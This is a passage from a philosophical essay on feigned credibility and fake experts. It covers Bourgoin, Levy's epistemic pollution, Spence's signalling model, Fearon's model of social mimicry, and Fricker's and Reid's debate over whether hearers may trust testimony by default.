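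Bourgoin fits both this definition and the three conditions for feigned credibility, but other cases fit only one of the two. A con artist who wants one widow's savings has no interest in public status, so Fuhrer and colleagues don't count him as a pseudoexpert, though he may well feign credibility. They also leave out crystal healers, because there is no expertise in crystal healing to imitate. A healer who knows his crystals do nothing still feigns credibility, since he lacks competence whether or not anyone else has it.

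A pseudoexpert may also be sincere. Fuhrer and colleagues discuss the French microbiologist Didier Raoult, who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. They report that he continued after ample evidence showed that it did not work, and that he addressed the public directly through the media and a YouTube channel with 500,000 followers. Because he has real scientific credentials, they class him as a "malevolent" pseudoexpert. Their evidence is that he seemed more interested in spreading his own ideas than in presenting the consensus fairly. That is not enough to support the label, since someone who believed in the drug might do the same. Showing that he feigned credibility would require evidence that he doubted what he was saying or knew that he was misleading people.

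They also conclude too quickly that Bourgoin lacked skill because he lacked training. Inventing his training showed that he would fake a sign of competence, but someone who has spent thirty years on murderers could still have learned a good deal about them. Inferring incompetence from a missing credential repeats the mistake that Elgin found in the early Royal Society.

### Hard cases

A woman who has taught herself medicine as thoroughly as any physician might forge a degree because no clinic will employ her without one. When a patient asks about chest pain, she knows the answer and gives it honestly. She has displayed a false sign to be believed, but she doesn't meet the lack condition, because she is a good informant on chest pain. It is a close case, though, because trustworthiness includes a good record of not deceiving people, and the forgery spoils hers. The verdict depends on judging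 her honesty question by question. She lies about where she trained, and a patient who finds out may reasonably wonder whether she also lies about how many of her patients recover.

The lack condition also covers an impostor whose answers are true. The man in the white coat tells everybody with chest pain that they are having a heart attack, and one day he is right. He would have said the same to someone with a pulled muscle, so he isn't competent, and his credibility is feigned even when his diagnosis is correct.

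The case is different if he has memorised a textbook. Fuhrer and colleagues describe a similar example from the philosopher Michel Croce, who says that someone who knows most of a field by heart but doesn't understand it is not an expert. But competence on a single question requires less than expertise. Where the textbook gives the answer, the memoriser believes the truth, and he would presumably have memorised a different answer if the facts had been different. He is in the same position as the woman with the forged degree until a patient has symptoms that the book doesn't mention.

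A sincere quack believes that his herbs cure cancer. He displays a certificate from a college of herbalism, and he wants patients to believe him because he thinks he can save them. He lacks competence and displays a sign of it, but he does not meet the pretence condition, so he is merely credible through error, although his sincerity does not help his patients. A quack who began as a fraud may be convinced by grateful customers that his herbs work. At some point he will then stop feigning, though his patients could not tell when.

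A speaker can also feign credibility using only true statements, since none of the conditions requires a falsehood. Fuhrer and colleagues report that the French essayist Idriss Aberkane claimed a doctorate in neuroscience when his was in management. A writer with a doctorate in management could give much the same impression without lying by printing "Dr" on the cover of a book about the brain. If he knows little about the brain, whether he is feigning credibility depends on pretence, that is, on whether he used the title so that readers would take him for a neuroscientist or merely because he puts it on everything.

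In a final case, a university press office describes a lecturer as a leading expert on epidemics because his department's staff list says so. The department copied the phrase from an old grant application, and the lecturer has never seen the list. Journalists now ring him about epidemics and print his guesses. Nobody meant to mislead them. Since no member of the university meets the pretence condition, the lecturer has mere credibility but not feigned credibility, unless an organisation can have a purpose that none of its members has.

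### Epistemic pollution

Such accidents matter more for their effect on the sign than for what they reveal about anyone's character. If universities often call non-experts "experts", the word in a press release becomes a poor guide to expertise. The philosopher Neil Levy calls this kind of damage epistemic pollution. In a polluted environment, Levy (2021) argues in *Bad Beliefs*, the cues people use to recognise expertise no longer correlate well with it. He thinks imitation of those cues is a major cause.

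One of Levy's examples is the American College of Pediatricians, which a small number of right-wing paediatricians set up to promote their views. When the College issued a statement condemning gender reassignment surgery, many people mistook it for the profession's consensus. The main body for paediatricians in the United States, the American Academy of Pediatrics, has a much more positive view of the surgery. Levy accepts that doctors may found a society to argue for a minority position. He objects that the College allowed or encouraged people to think it spoke for paediatricians in general, which he thinks it probably intended.

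The College's founders are real paediatricians, and each word of its name is accurate, but it may be feigning the authority to report what the profession thinks. That depends on what the founders intended, and the name is weak evidence of their intent because there are few possible names for a national society of paediatricians. Levy has stronger evidence in another case. People who deny climate change set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose name resembles that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They also gave its reports the same format and sections. Together with the name, this looks like an attempt to make readers confuse the two panels, though a critic might copy the format just to answer the official reports point by point.

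Pollution also harms honest experts. Levy describes how drug companies worked with the scientific publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. When this became known, people had reason to trust Elsevier's real journals less. Someone who knows that fakes are common may sensibly discount a genuine sign of reliability, so the expert who displays it loses credibility she deserves.

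Levy notes that some people who pollute by creating parallel institutions are not trying to deceive anyone, and may think of them as genuine alternatives. Respectable institutions can pollute too, as when one Malaysian university urged its staff to cite one another, which would have made their work look more influential than it was.

Even sound research can mislead if someone selects which findings to publicise. Tobacco companies paid university scientists to study other causes of cancer, such as genetics and indoor pollution. Much of the work was legitimate, and the causes were real but rare. Levy also reports a model by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall in which propagandists fund or promote only well-conducted studies that happen to support a false conclusion. Policymakers who listen to the propagandists can become increasingly confident of a falsehood while scientists converge on the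 truth, even if the policymakers also listen to the scientists.

Small studies suit this purpose best because chance affects their results more. Suppose a product makes six users in ten ill, and a trial looks reassuring if fewer than half of its subjects fall ill. A trial with ten subjects will look reassuring about 17 per cent of the time, and one with a hundred subjects less than 2 per cent. A company that can afford a thousand subjects could run ten large trials and probably get no reassuring results. If it runs a hundred small ones, it can expect about seventeen to publicise. Each of the seventeen is a genuine trial, accurately reported. But if the company presents them as a fair sample of the evidence, knowing that they are not, it feigns honesty and meets all three conditions.

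Levy (2025) defends epistemic environmentalism, the view that we should worry less about the reasoning of individuals and more about their surroundings. Levy argues that this approach is a better way to improve what people believe than lessons in critical thinking or intellectual virtue.

### Does expertise require public trust?

People who speak of fake experts assume that someone can lack expertise no matter how many people trust them, and can have it even if nobody does. In *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023) reject the second assumption for experts on questions that affect the public: "One cannot be that type of expert without being trusted as an expert."

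Giubilini and colleagues start from a disagreement over vaccinating children. In September 2021 the committee that advises the British government on vaccination declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15, because it was uncertain how large the potential harms were. Officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. Parents could not work out for themselves which group was right. Giubilini and colleagues argue that if experts were simply the people most likely to have true beliefs, we could identify them only if we already knew the truth. They infer that trust is part of what expertise is, because in practice we credit people with expertise before we can check what they say.

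This inference confuses how we recognise experts with what makes them experts. Fred could see the tiger whether or not any villager trusted him.

Making expertise depend on public trust also has odd consequences, as Watson (2025) points out in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*. The public could never distrust an expert, because anyone it distrusted wouldn't be one. It is also unclear how many people would have to trust someone for him to be an expert. Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth, was right even though nobody believed her. Watson therefore suggests a more charitable reading, on which the public must see reasons to trust someone before he has expert *authority*, but his knowledge and skill do not depend on what the public thinks.

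Watson rejects the view even in this form. Giubilini and colleagues had called agreement among experts a kind of majority rule that bad incentives can corrupt. Watson replies that a consensus that has survived years of training, independent review and criticism is worth much more than a majority vote. If the experts really are divided, as they were over vaccinating children, Watson thinks everybody should suspend judgement, including other experts. A committee would not be right about the vaccine just because it was humbler and more open than the other.

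Watson also argues that the trust that matters is trust among experts, who cannot repeat all of one another's work. The public's approval adds nothing to the case for a theory. Doctors once believed that bad air from decaying matter caused disease. Even if modern readers found their books humbler and more honest than those of the scientists who discovered germs, that would be no reason to return to the bad-air theory.

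Watson's example of the public getting its way is the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation that Shell planned to sink in 1995. Environmental groups objected, and Shell broke it up on land instead. Later analysis, which all parties accepted, found that sinking it would have been better for the environment. The case shows that the side the public trusts can be wrong, but one case can't show that experts generally know best, especially as Watson mentions that academics supported the protesters.

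The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Giubilini and colleagues define expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts to provide reliable information in their field, which is close to what Fricker calls credibility. Watson uses the same term for something much closer to what Fricker calls rational authority. Experts do also need trust in one sense. Fuhrer and colleagues include public recognition in their account of an expert "in the fullest sense", because an adviser whom nobody believes cannot do the job.

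None of this would make a successful impostor an expert. Giubilini and colleagues say that trust is necessary for expertise, but not that it is enough, and they distinguish experts who are likely to be believed from experts who deserve to be. Impostors are a bigger problem for the view that reputation is enough. Fuhrer and colleagues point out that, on this view, a pseudoexpert could only be someone who claimed a reputation he didn't have. Bourgoin had the reputation for decades, so he would have been a real expert until the investigation.

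Giubilini and colleagues want experts to earn trust by being open about uncertainty, disagreement and the values behind their advice. Watson doubts that this would work. When hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, the public got an unusually frank view of how scientists talk to one another. Many readers mistook ordinary scientific practice for misconduct and trusted the scientists less. Humility can also be feigned, since a fraud can admit that he might be wrong as easily as an honest scientist can, and his audience may believe him more for it.

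## When a sign separates reliable speakers from mimics

Humility is easy to feign, so a hearer learns little from it. How much she can learn from any sign depends on how often reliable and unreliable speakers each show it. A reliable speaker here is one with rational authority.

### How much a sign is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, combines these two frequencies with the share of speakers who are reliable in the first place. Call that share *r*. Let *h* be the proportion of reliable speakers who show the sign, and *f* the proportion of unreliable speakers who show it. The probability that a speaker with the sign is reliable is then

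*rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

The top line counts the reliable speakers who show the sign, and the bottom line counts everyone who shows it.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who give medical advice in a town are reliable, and that 95 per cent of the reliable ones wear a white coat. The table shows what a patient can infer from the coat if 20 per cent of the unreliable advisers also wear one, and if 90 per cent do.

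| Out of 100 advisers | 20% of the unreliable wear a coat | 90% of the unreliable wear a coat |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, with a coat | 57 | 57 |
| Unreliable, with a coat | 8 | 36 |
| Reliable, without a coat | 3 | 3 |
| Unreliable, without a coat | 32 | 4 |
| Chance that an adviser with a coat is reliable | 57/65, or 0.88 | 57/93, or 0.61 |
| Chance that an adviser without a coat is reliable | 3/35, or 0.09 | 3/7, or 0.43 |

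Before she sees what an adviser is wearing, the patient should put the chance that he is reliable at 0.6. Seeing a coat raises this to 0.88 in the first case but only to 0.61 in the second, where a coat is hardly worth looking for, even though reliable advisers dress the same way in both cases.

A missing coat is strong evidence against an adviser in the first case. In the second, it is weaker evidence, and the patient will seldom see an adviser without a coat. If every unreliable adviser wore a coat, the only advisers without one would be three reliable ones who hadn't bothered, so a missing coat would prove reliability.

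Some reliable people go without a sign because they don't need it. Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, model a job market in which some employers can partly judge applicants for themselves. Some able workers then skip the education that would signal their ability, and the better-informed employers hire them anyway. If half the town's reliable advisers had no coat for reasons like this, and 20 per cent of the unreliable ones wore one, an adviser without a coat would still have a 48 per cent chance of being reliable. A patient who dismissed him would make the mistake Elgin warned about.

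The value of a sign also depends on what share of advisers are reliable. If 10 per cent are reliable, and the coat is as common in each group as in the first case, the probability that an adviser in a coat is reliable is only 0.35.

Looking for further signs helps a patient only to the extent that a mimic finds them harder to collect than a doctor does. If a stethoscope is as informative as a coat, and people within each group choose the two independently, an adviser with both is reliable with a probability of 0.97. But a man who buys a coat to pass as a doctor will probably buy a stethoscope too. If the same people always have both, the patient learns nothing more from the second sign.

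### Mimicry as a second problem of trust

In "Trust in Signs" (2001), the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta start from the fact that nobody can see honesty or good nature directly. They call such hidden qualities *krypta*, and the features that people can observe *manifesta*. An honest person who wants others to trust her therefore has to give some observable sign of her honesty. Beckert (2005), in *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*, lists clothing, body language, ways of speaking and company logos among possible manifesta.

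Bacharach and Gambetta distinguish two problems of trust, as Cook explains in *Trust in Society*, the volume containing their chapter. The primary problem is whether I can trust a person to do a particular thing. I try to solve it by looking for signs that she has the right qualities, which creates the secondary problem of whether I can trust those signs. A mimic displays the signs of a quality she lacks so that others will think she has it. For example, if patients trust people in white coats, anyone who wants their trust has a reason to wear one.

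Biologists study the same problem in animals. Some harmless snakes have evolved the coloured rings of the venomous coral snake, so predators avoid them. Artiga and Paternotte argue in *Deception as Mimicry* (2023) that deception in general is a kind of mimicry, in which a copied feature has the function of giving an observer a false impression. Their definition doesn't require an intention, so it covers snakes and stick insects as well as swindlers. They add that mimics of this kind do better when they are rare. As the harmless snakes multiply, predators have less reason to avoid the rings, and the coral snakes lose some protection. The coral snakes would then benefit from looking different, and the mimics from copying their new appearance.

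### Signs that mimics cannot afford

People can choose signs that mimics will find hard to copy, whereas coral snakes can only evolve away from their mimics. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when this is possible. He considered employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be and must judge by what they can see. He used the term *indices* for features that applicants cannot alter, such as age, and *signals* for those, such as education, that they can alter by spending money, time or effort.

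In his main example, some workers produce goods worth 1 and others produce goods worth 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs the more productive workers *y*/2 in money, time and effort, and costs the others *y*. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

A less productive worker who gets the education is left with 2 − *y\**. If *y\** is more than 1, this is less than the 1 she would get without the education, so she will do without it. A more productive worker is left with 2 − *y\**/2, so she will get the education if *y\** is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. The employer believes that educated workers are more productive, and every new set of workers confirms it.

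For Spence, a signal can distinguish applicants only if it costs the capable less than the incapable. If education cost both groups *y*, a requirement below 1 would attract everybody and one above 1 nobody, so the employer could learn nothing from it. In a passage that Beckert quotes, Bacharach and Gambetta apply this idea to trust, arguing that a sign is secure against mimicry if people who have the quality can afford to display it and opportunists cannot.

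In *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023) argue that signals stay honest when cheating would not benefit the cheat, and that a burden on honest signallers is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. In their experiment, people played a signalling game, and honesty appeared whenever different types of signaller faced different trade-offs, whether an honest signal brought its sender an immediate loss, no loss or a gain. The paper rejects outright the "handicap principle" that the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975, which holds that an animal's signal is reliable because it wastes resources that only a strong animal can spare. Readers of Spence sometimes draw a similar conclusion, that a sign must burden its sender to be honest.

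In Spence's example, if more productive workers could get education free, it would still separate them from less productive workers at any requirement above 1. The less productive forgo education because it would cost them more than the 1 unit of extra pay it would bring, and the cost to the more productive does not affect that decision. Similarly, a host whose guests suspect him of poisoning the wine can drink some first, which he can do safely only if the wine is not poisoned.

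When honest people do have to spend something to show a sign, they may spend a lot. In Spence's example, suppose that a fifth of the workers are less productive. An employer who couldn't tell them apart would pay everyone the average, 1.8. If the employer requires an education level of 1.5 for the higher wage, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones get 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them 1.25. The employer can now tell the two groups apart, but every worker is worse off than at the average wage.

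A sign can also separate people by the wrong quality. Spence notes that a signal may be easier to acquire for people with one kind of ability but not for those with another. Medical school is much harder for someone with no aptitude for medicine, so a genuine degree is good evidence of competence. But a dishonest student with that aptitude will find it no harder than an equally able honest one, so the degree is no evidence of trustworthiness.

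Beckert doubts that hearers can often rely on signs in this way. Speakers know that signs matter and invest more and more in them, so signs multiply faster than hearers can learn to interpret them. He also takes up the economist Partha Dasgupta's point that a dishonest person may be willing to spend more on looking trustworthy than an honest one, which happens easily when the dishonest person has more to gain. Suppose an honest financial adviser earns £1,000 from a client and a swindler takes £50,000. If an impressive office costs £5,000 per client, only the swindler can afford one, so a client who trusts advisers with impressive offices will find only swindlers.

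Beckert concludes that people who decide to trust others cannot be calculating rationally from signs, and that trust works more like a tranquilliser that lets them act despite their uncertainty. That may well describe many sales conversations, but it is a weak objection to Bacharach and Gambetta, because their condition explains why the office fails as a sign. They never claimed that most signs satisfy it, and Beckert acknowledges that they discuss at length how people fake signs.

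### When faking pays

Many signs are cheap enough for a mimic to copy. She may still be deterred if she expects hearers to catch her and make her pay for it. Suppose that a successful fake brings her a benefit *b*, that faking costs her *c* whether or not it succeeds, and that she pays a penalty *L* if hearers catch her. If they catch her with probability *q*, her average gain is

(1 − *q*)*b* − *qL* − *c*

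This is greater than zero, and faking pays, as long as

*q* < (*b* − *c*) / (*b* + *L*)

With a benefit of 100, a cost of 10 and a penalty of 200, the threshold is 90/300, or 0.3, so a mimic will fake the sign if she expects hearers to catch her less than 30 per cent of the time. If the cost *c* is greater than the benefit *b*, the threshold falls below zero and a mimic loses by faking even when nobody checks. The cost alone then separates reliable speakers from mimics. It can include the discomfort of pretending, so *c* may be very high for a person with a strong conscience.

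The deterrents can replace one another. Raising the penalty from 200 to 800 lowers the threshold to 0.1, and so does raising the cost of faking from 10 to 70. Raising the benefit to 1,000 lifts the threshold to 0.83. With no penalty, the original mimic will fake unless hearers catch her at least 90 per cent of the time.

Severe penalties for mimics cannot replace accurate checks, because hearers will sometimes accuse honest speakers too. Suppose that hearers wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest speakers and believe the rest, who each gain 100. With a penalty of 200, an honest speaker can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200, or 85, before subtracting whatever she gives up to produce the sign. With a penalty of 2,000, she can expect to lose 5, so she will do better to keep quiet.

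### Fearon's model of social mimicry

So far the chance of detection has been fixed, but in practice hearers check more when they think there are more fakes, and people fake less when they expect more checks. In *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, the political scientist James Fearon (2013) models both decisions together, comparing faking to bluffing in poker and checking to calling a bluff.

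Suppose that a hospital hires doctors on the strength of their diplomas. Checking a diploma costs it £50, and an impostor on the staff costs it £10,000. A check exposes an impostor half the time and, as Fearon assumes, never exposes a genuine doctor by mistake. If 4 per cent of the applicants with diplomas are impostors, a check saves the hospital 0.04 × 0.5 × £10,000 on average, which is £200, and is well worth £50. If only 0.5 per cent are impostors, a check saves £25 and isn't worth making. The hospital breaks even when 1 per cent are impostors. In general, checking pays when the share of mimics among those who show the sign is greater than

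*k* / (*sD*)

where *k* is the cost of a check, *s* is the chance that a check exposes a mimic, and *D* is the damage that an undetected mimic does.

The share of impostors among applicants is stable only at 1 per cent. Above that, the hospital will check more diplomas, and fewer impostors will think it worth applying. Below it, the hospital will save money by checking fewer, and more impostors will apply. Fearon also simulates the two sides adjusting to each other. They settle quickly at the predicted levels, unless the checkers overreact so much that they swing between checking everyone and checking no one.

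Impostors' payoffs determine how much checking it takes to deter them, but they don't appear in the formula for the stable share. Suppose that all impostors have the payoffs from the earlier example, so that a detection rate of 0.3 is just enough to deter them. Since a check exposes only half of them, the hospital has to check 60 per cent of applicants. If the benefit of passing as a doctor doubles to 200, the threshold rises to 190/400, or 0.475, and the hospital has to check 95 per cent. More people are tempted at first, but the hospital increases its checks until the share of impostors returns to 1 per cent. If instead an impostor does £20,000 of damage, the hospital checks until the share falls to 0.5 per cent. The rate of mimicry therefore depends on how much the targets gain by catching mimics and how much it costs to catch them.

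This result holds only when the targets check some people and not others. If they check no one, because there are few potential mimics or because mimics do little harm, everyone who gains by faking will fake. They may also check everyone and still fail to deter mimicry. If the benefit of passing as a doctor rises to 300, the threshold is 0.58, but the hospital would expose only half of the impostors by checking every diploma. In both cases, the mimics' payoffs do affect how many people try. Fearon concludes that if higher stakes make passing more valuable to mimics and more damaging to targets, mimicry will first increase, then decrease once the targets start checking, and increase again once they are checking everybody. He admits that this makes it hard to find any simple pattern in real data.

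By Bayes' rule, a white coat is weaker evidence of reliability in a town with more quacks, if a fixed proportion of quacks wear one. In the model, a smaller proportion of quacks will risk the coat where there are more of them. If patients start to check whenever more than 12 per cent of the people in coats are quacks, about 88 per cent of coat-wearers will be reliable however many quacks live in the town, so long as patients go on checking some coats and not others.

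Fearon applies the model to the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which the mimics were Tutsis trying to pass as Hutus to save their lives. As far as anyone knows, surprisingly few tried, which the model can explain. The killers cared a great deal about finding mimics and could identify them accurately, because people carried identity cards that stated their tribe and neighbours knew one another's families. Fearon warns that the evidence about how many tried is thin.

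The model fits American tax audits less well. Falsifying a return takes almost no effort, and the tax authority audited only about one return in 130. At that rate, people would be indifferent between cheating and honesty only if they thought the penalty was about 130 times the gain. Fearon suspects that the authority audits less than it would if it were trying to collect as much tax as the law allows, because voters dislike audits and Congress prefers few of them.

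In the model, the harm that matters is the harm to whoever decides whether to check. A shop that sells alcohol to a teenager with a false identity card may lose its licence, but the assistant at the till mostly wants to avoid an argument. Journalists are often in the assistant's position. A producer who invited Stéphane Bourgoin to talk about serial killers would have had to spend time checking his claim of FBI training, while much of the harm from his being a fraud would have fallen on viewers. This may be one reason his deception lasted thirty years.

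An organisation can do better by committing itself to checking everyone, as some shops do with a sign at the till. In the middle case, where a shop would otherwise check only some customers, the extra checks deter enough mimics to justify their expense, provided that the commitment itself costs little. The commitment has to be binding, because once nearly all the mimics have gone, each check seems a waste of effort and a shop that is free to stop will be tempted to.

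All this assumes that targets know how good they are at catching mimics. They often can't know, because successful mimics go unnoticed. Suppose a hospital's checks expose nine impostors in a year. If the hospital believes its checks catch 90 per cent of impostors, it will conclude that one got through, but if they actually catch only half, nine did. Fearon thinks that people tend to overestimate their ability to catch mimics and so check too little, and that mimics can exploit this by sharing information about who got through. Would-be mimics may also overestimate their risk of being caught. If the penalties are frightening and they don't know one another, they may pass up many chances that would have succeeded.

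### Loss of credibility as a penalty

A hospital can dismiss an impostor and a court can fine him, but in ordinary conversation the usual penalty for a false statement is that people stop believing the speaker. In *A Credibility-Backed Norm for Testimony*, the philosopher Matt Weiner (2020) argues that testimony is subject to a norm with this penalty, so that if a speaker testifies falsely, it is appropriate for hearers to give her less credibility in future.

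He derives the norm from what hearers have reason to believe. A person who says something false was insincere if she didn't believe it and wrong about the subject if she did. Hearers who find out have evidence that she lacks trustworthiness or competence, and they should trust her less for the same reason they should stop relying on a faulty thermometer. They need not see this as punishing her. If she was insincere, they have reason to doubt what she says on every subject.

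Weiner thinks an honest mistake about one subject also reduces a speaker's credibility on others, because it shows a lack of what he calls circumspection, the habit of speaking only about what one knows. When a circumspect person volunteers an opinion on birds, hearers can infer that she knows about birds. If she then misidentifies a common one, they have less reason to infer that she knows about mushrooms when she talks about them.

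Loss of credibility is a crude penalty for false testimony, because people sometimes say false things on excellent evidence. A doctor who reaches a wrong diagnosis by following all the test results may have shown that she reasons well. Weiner therefore leaves open whether the norm requires true testimony or only justified testimony. Hearers can more easily find out whether a statement was true than what evidence the speaker had, which favours requiring truth. But if they penalise every falsehood, careful speakers again risk being wrongly accused, and some will keep useful opinions to themselves.

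Weiner's norm concerns what hearers ought to do, and he stresses that they may not do it. They may never learn that the speaker was wrong, although her reputation or position may reflect her record even if they do not know it. They may also penalise the wrong people. Weiner compares disbelieving members of a marginalised group out of prejudice to convicting people of crimes they did not commit. Such failures do not invalidate the norm, but a mimic will consider only what hearers are likely to do. If they seldom discover her falsehoods, or forgive a speaker with the right accent, she has little reason to fear the penalty they ought to impose.

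Losing credibility is a penalty for a speaker only if she wants to be believed again. Weiner builds a version of this requirement into his account of sanctions. He counts losing a power as a sanction when people who do the kind of thing that leads to the loss typically intend to go on using the power. In the United States, a film with certain swear words gets a rating that stops cinemas from selling tickets to unaccompanied children. Weiner does not count this as a penalty for swearing, because film-makers often accept the smaller audience in order to make the film they want. The loss of credibility does qualify as a sanction, because people who testify typically intend to go on being believed.

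A particular speaker may differ from the typical one. Take the mimic who gains 100 by faking at a cost of 10, and suppose she expects ten more clients, each worth 50 to her, who would all leave if she were exposed. She has 500 to lose, so her threshold is 90/600, or 0.15. On her last day before retirement she has no clients left to lose, and if nothing else deters her, the threshold is 0.9. If she was honest in earlier years only to keep her clients, they can infer little from that record about what she will do that day, though they may regard it as the best evidence they have. The same goes for a swindler who leaves town every week, or anyone who can start again under a new name.

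Spence says that job applicants are in the market too seldom to build a reputation for accurate signalling, and that the cost of the signal substitutes for one. A stranger can therefore convince hearers, even if they will never meet again, with a sign that would have cost a mimic more than the deception was worth.

If no such sign exists, a speaker can voluntarily hand over valuables that she forfeits if she breaks trust. Beckert mentions work by Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie on such "hostages". An adviser who is about to retire might leave a deposit of 200 with a third party, to be returned after a year if her advice was honest. An honest adviser expects to get it back, so it costs her little. For a mimic, the deposit restores the penalty of 200 and lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3. But the mimic loses the deposit only if someone discovers within the year that she was pretending.

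## Whether hearers can detect a feigned sign

The hearer has the first chance to detect a mimic. Philosophers disagree about how hard hearers have to try, and psychologists have measured how well hearers do when they have only a stranger's words and manner to judge by.

### The duty to monitor

In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) argues that a hearer should always assess a speaker before believing him. Her opponents think that hearers have a presumptive right to believe, which means that a hearer may assume without evidence that a speaker is reliable, unless she has strong evidence that he isn't.

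One argument for this right is that people learn a great deal from testimony, even though hearers generally can't confirm that a speaker is reliable. If they needed confirmation, they would learn almost nothing, so they must be entitled to trust without it. Elizabeth Fricker replies that hearers often can get the confirmation they need. She agrees that nobody could show testimony in general to be reliable without relying on testimony, because children acquire their language and most of their picture of the world by simply trusting people. But she argues that a hearer only has to judge whether this speaker is reliable about this statement. A hearer can expect a notoriously inaccurate man to know what he had for breakfast, and can doubt a careful friend's account of a quarrel that still upsets him.

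The hearer must assess whether the speaker means what he says and whether he is competent on the question. Elizabeth Fricker requires only that the hearer would notice and respond if the speaker showed signs of insincerity or incompetence, not that she vet everyone thoroughly. Much of this happens unconsciously, so a hearer who distrusts someone may be able to say only that she didn't like the look of him.

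If the hearer is alert and notices nothing wrong, she may take the speaker to be sincere. She may also take him to be competent on everyday matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, where they work and what is on the table in front of them. On other subjects she needs specific reasons to think he knows, so a stranger's word isn't enough to establish what is causing her chest pain.

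A good record is one reason to trust a speaker, but Elizabeth Fricker thinks it is better to understand why he says what he does. Bertrand Russell imagined a chicken that trusts the man who feeds it every day, until the day he wrings its neck. Fricker remarks that the chicken would have been less surprised if it had understood why the man was feeding it. Clients who rely on an adviser's record are in the same position if she has been honest only to keep their business and is about to retire, because she will soon have no reason to stay honest.

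### The right to believe by default

The best-known early defender of the presumptive right is the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Children begin by trusting nearly everything. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Reid observed that if people learned to trust from experience, children would begin by trusting little and trust more as they grew up. He concluded that trust is a gift of nature, which experience then restrains.

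Children are still a difficulty for the view that hearers need positive reasons to believe testimony, since a three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to check her parents' record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise, which it traces to a 1995 paper by Elizabeth Fricker, on which adults need positive reasons and young children do not. It also describes a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel. She knows nothing about him, yet she seems justified in believing him. Defenders of the view answer that she can draw on the context. She may be able to see, for instance, that he isn't a tourist and has nothing to gain by misdirecting her.

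The presumptive right permits someone to believe an anonymous blogger's medical claim if she has no particular reason to doubt it. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson try to prevent this kind of gullibility by requiring the hearer to be sensitive to warning signs. Elizabeth Fricker thinks that a right to believe people without assessing them makes little sense if the hearer must also keep watching for reasons not to. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that the two sides are now arguing mostly about a label.

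On sincerity that seems right, because both sides tell the hearer to stay alert and to believe if she sees nothing wrong. But they differ on competence. The blogger's reader may be alert and find no warning signs, because a plain page of text contains hardly anything that could serve as one. Elizabeth Fricker would still want a reason to think that the blogger knows medicine. Under the default right, an impostor can be believed by doing nothing suspicious, but to meet Fricker's requirement he has to display a sign of competence, which a good mimic will do.

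### The perfect mimic

Suppose an impostor works in a real clinic, whose managers he has also fooled. His diploma is a flawless forgery, and his manner is calm and kind. He tells a patient that her chest pain is a strained muscle when she is having a heart attack.

Under the default right, the patient is justified in believing the impostor, because she had no reason to doubt him. Elizabeth Fricker says that on specialist subjects a hearer needs knowledge of the speaker's abilities, and the patient can't know that the impostor is competent, because he isn't. But Fricker also allows a hearer to rely on evidence that is less than conclusive, and a diploma and a post at a clinic are good evidence. The patient paid attention and had reasons, so she is justified and not to blame. In her later paper *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker adds that if hearers had to be able to see through a perfect liar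 whom they had no reason to suspect, nobody could justifiably believe anything on another person's word.

The two views differ on a second patient, who spends the appointment looking at her phone and would not have noticed even an obvious misspelling on the diploma. On the simplest version of the default right, she is justified too, since she was aware of no reason for doubt. On Elizabeth Fricker's view she is not, even though paying attention would not have helped her. She would have believed a clumsy fraud just as readily, which is a fault in how she forms beliefs. That fault doesn't make her responsible for the harm, which would have happened even if she had paid attention.

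Now suppose the pain really is a strained muscle. The first patient's belief is justified and true, but most philosophers would deny that she knows what is wrong with her. The impostor would have said the same whatever the cause, and as Elizabeth Fricker puts it, a speaker without knowledge has no goods to hand over. Klijnman (2023), in *When Citizens Don't Know Whom to Believe*, gives a similar example in which Robin reads a fake news article, perfectly disguised as genuine, claiming that an election candidate spent the night in hospital after a mental breakdown. The writers made this up, but the candidate happened to spend that night in hospital after falling down the stairs. Robin correctly believes that she was there, but he doesn't know it.

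Cases where the speaker knows the truth and tells it, but might easily have lied, are harder to judge. Elizabeth Fricker imagines a husband, Cyril, whose wife Maud had always been honest with him until she recently began an affair. When she comes home late she always says that she was working, which is usually true, and Cyril can't tell when it isn't. Many philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they could not easily have formed a similar false belief in the same way. By that standard, Cyril never knows that Maud was at the office. Fricker thinks he does know on the honest evenings, because Maud knows where she was and tells him.

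She is inclined to say the same about someone who happens to ask the one reliable informant in a place full of unreliable ones. If she is right, a patient in a town full of perfect impostors can learn her diagnosis from the only real doctor. Klijnman's discussion suggests otherwise. In her example, Sam believes a credible news source but could easily have trusted a fake one, so Sam doesn't have knowledge on theories that require it to be safe from such errors. Elizabeth Fricker accepts that a hearer who could not easily have gone wrong is better off, and thinks people hesitate mainly over where to draw the line for "knowledge". Wherever that line falls, the impostors have harmed even the patients who never meet them, because those patients' true beliefs are now less secure.

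### How well people spot liars

Few people feign signs of reliability perfectly, and Elizabeth Fricker assumed in 1994 that hearers would catch many of those who don't. She wrote that a speaker's manner very often betrays his insincerity because there are few "expert dissimulators amongst us".

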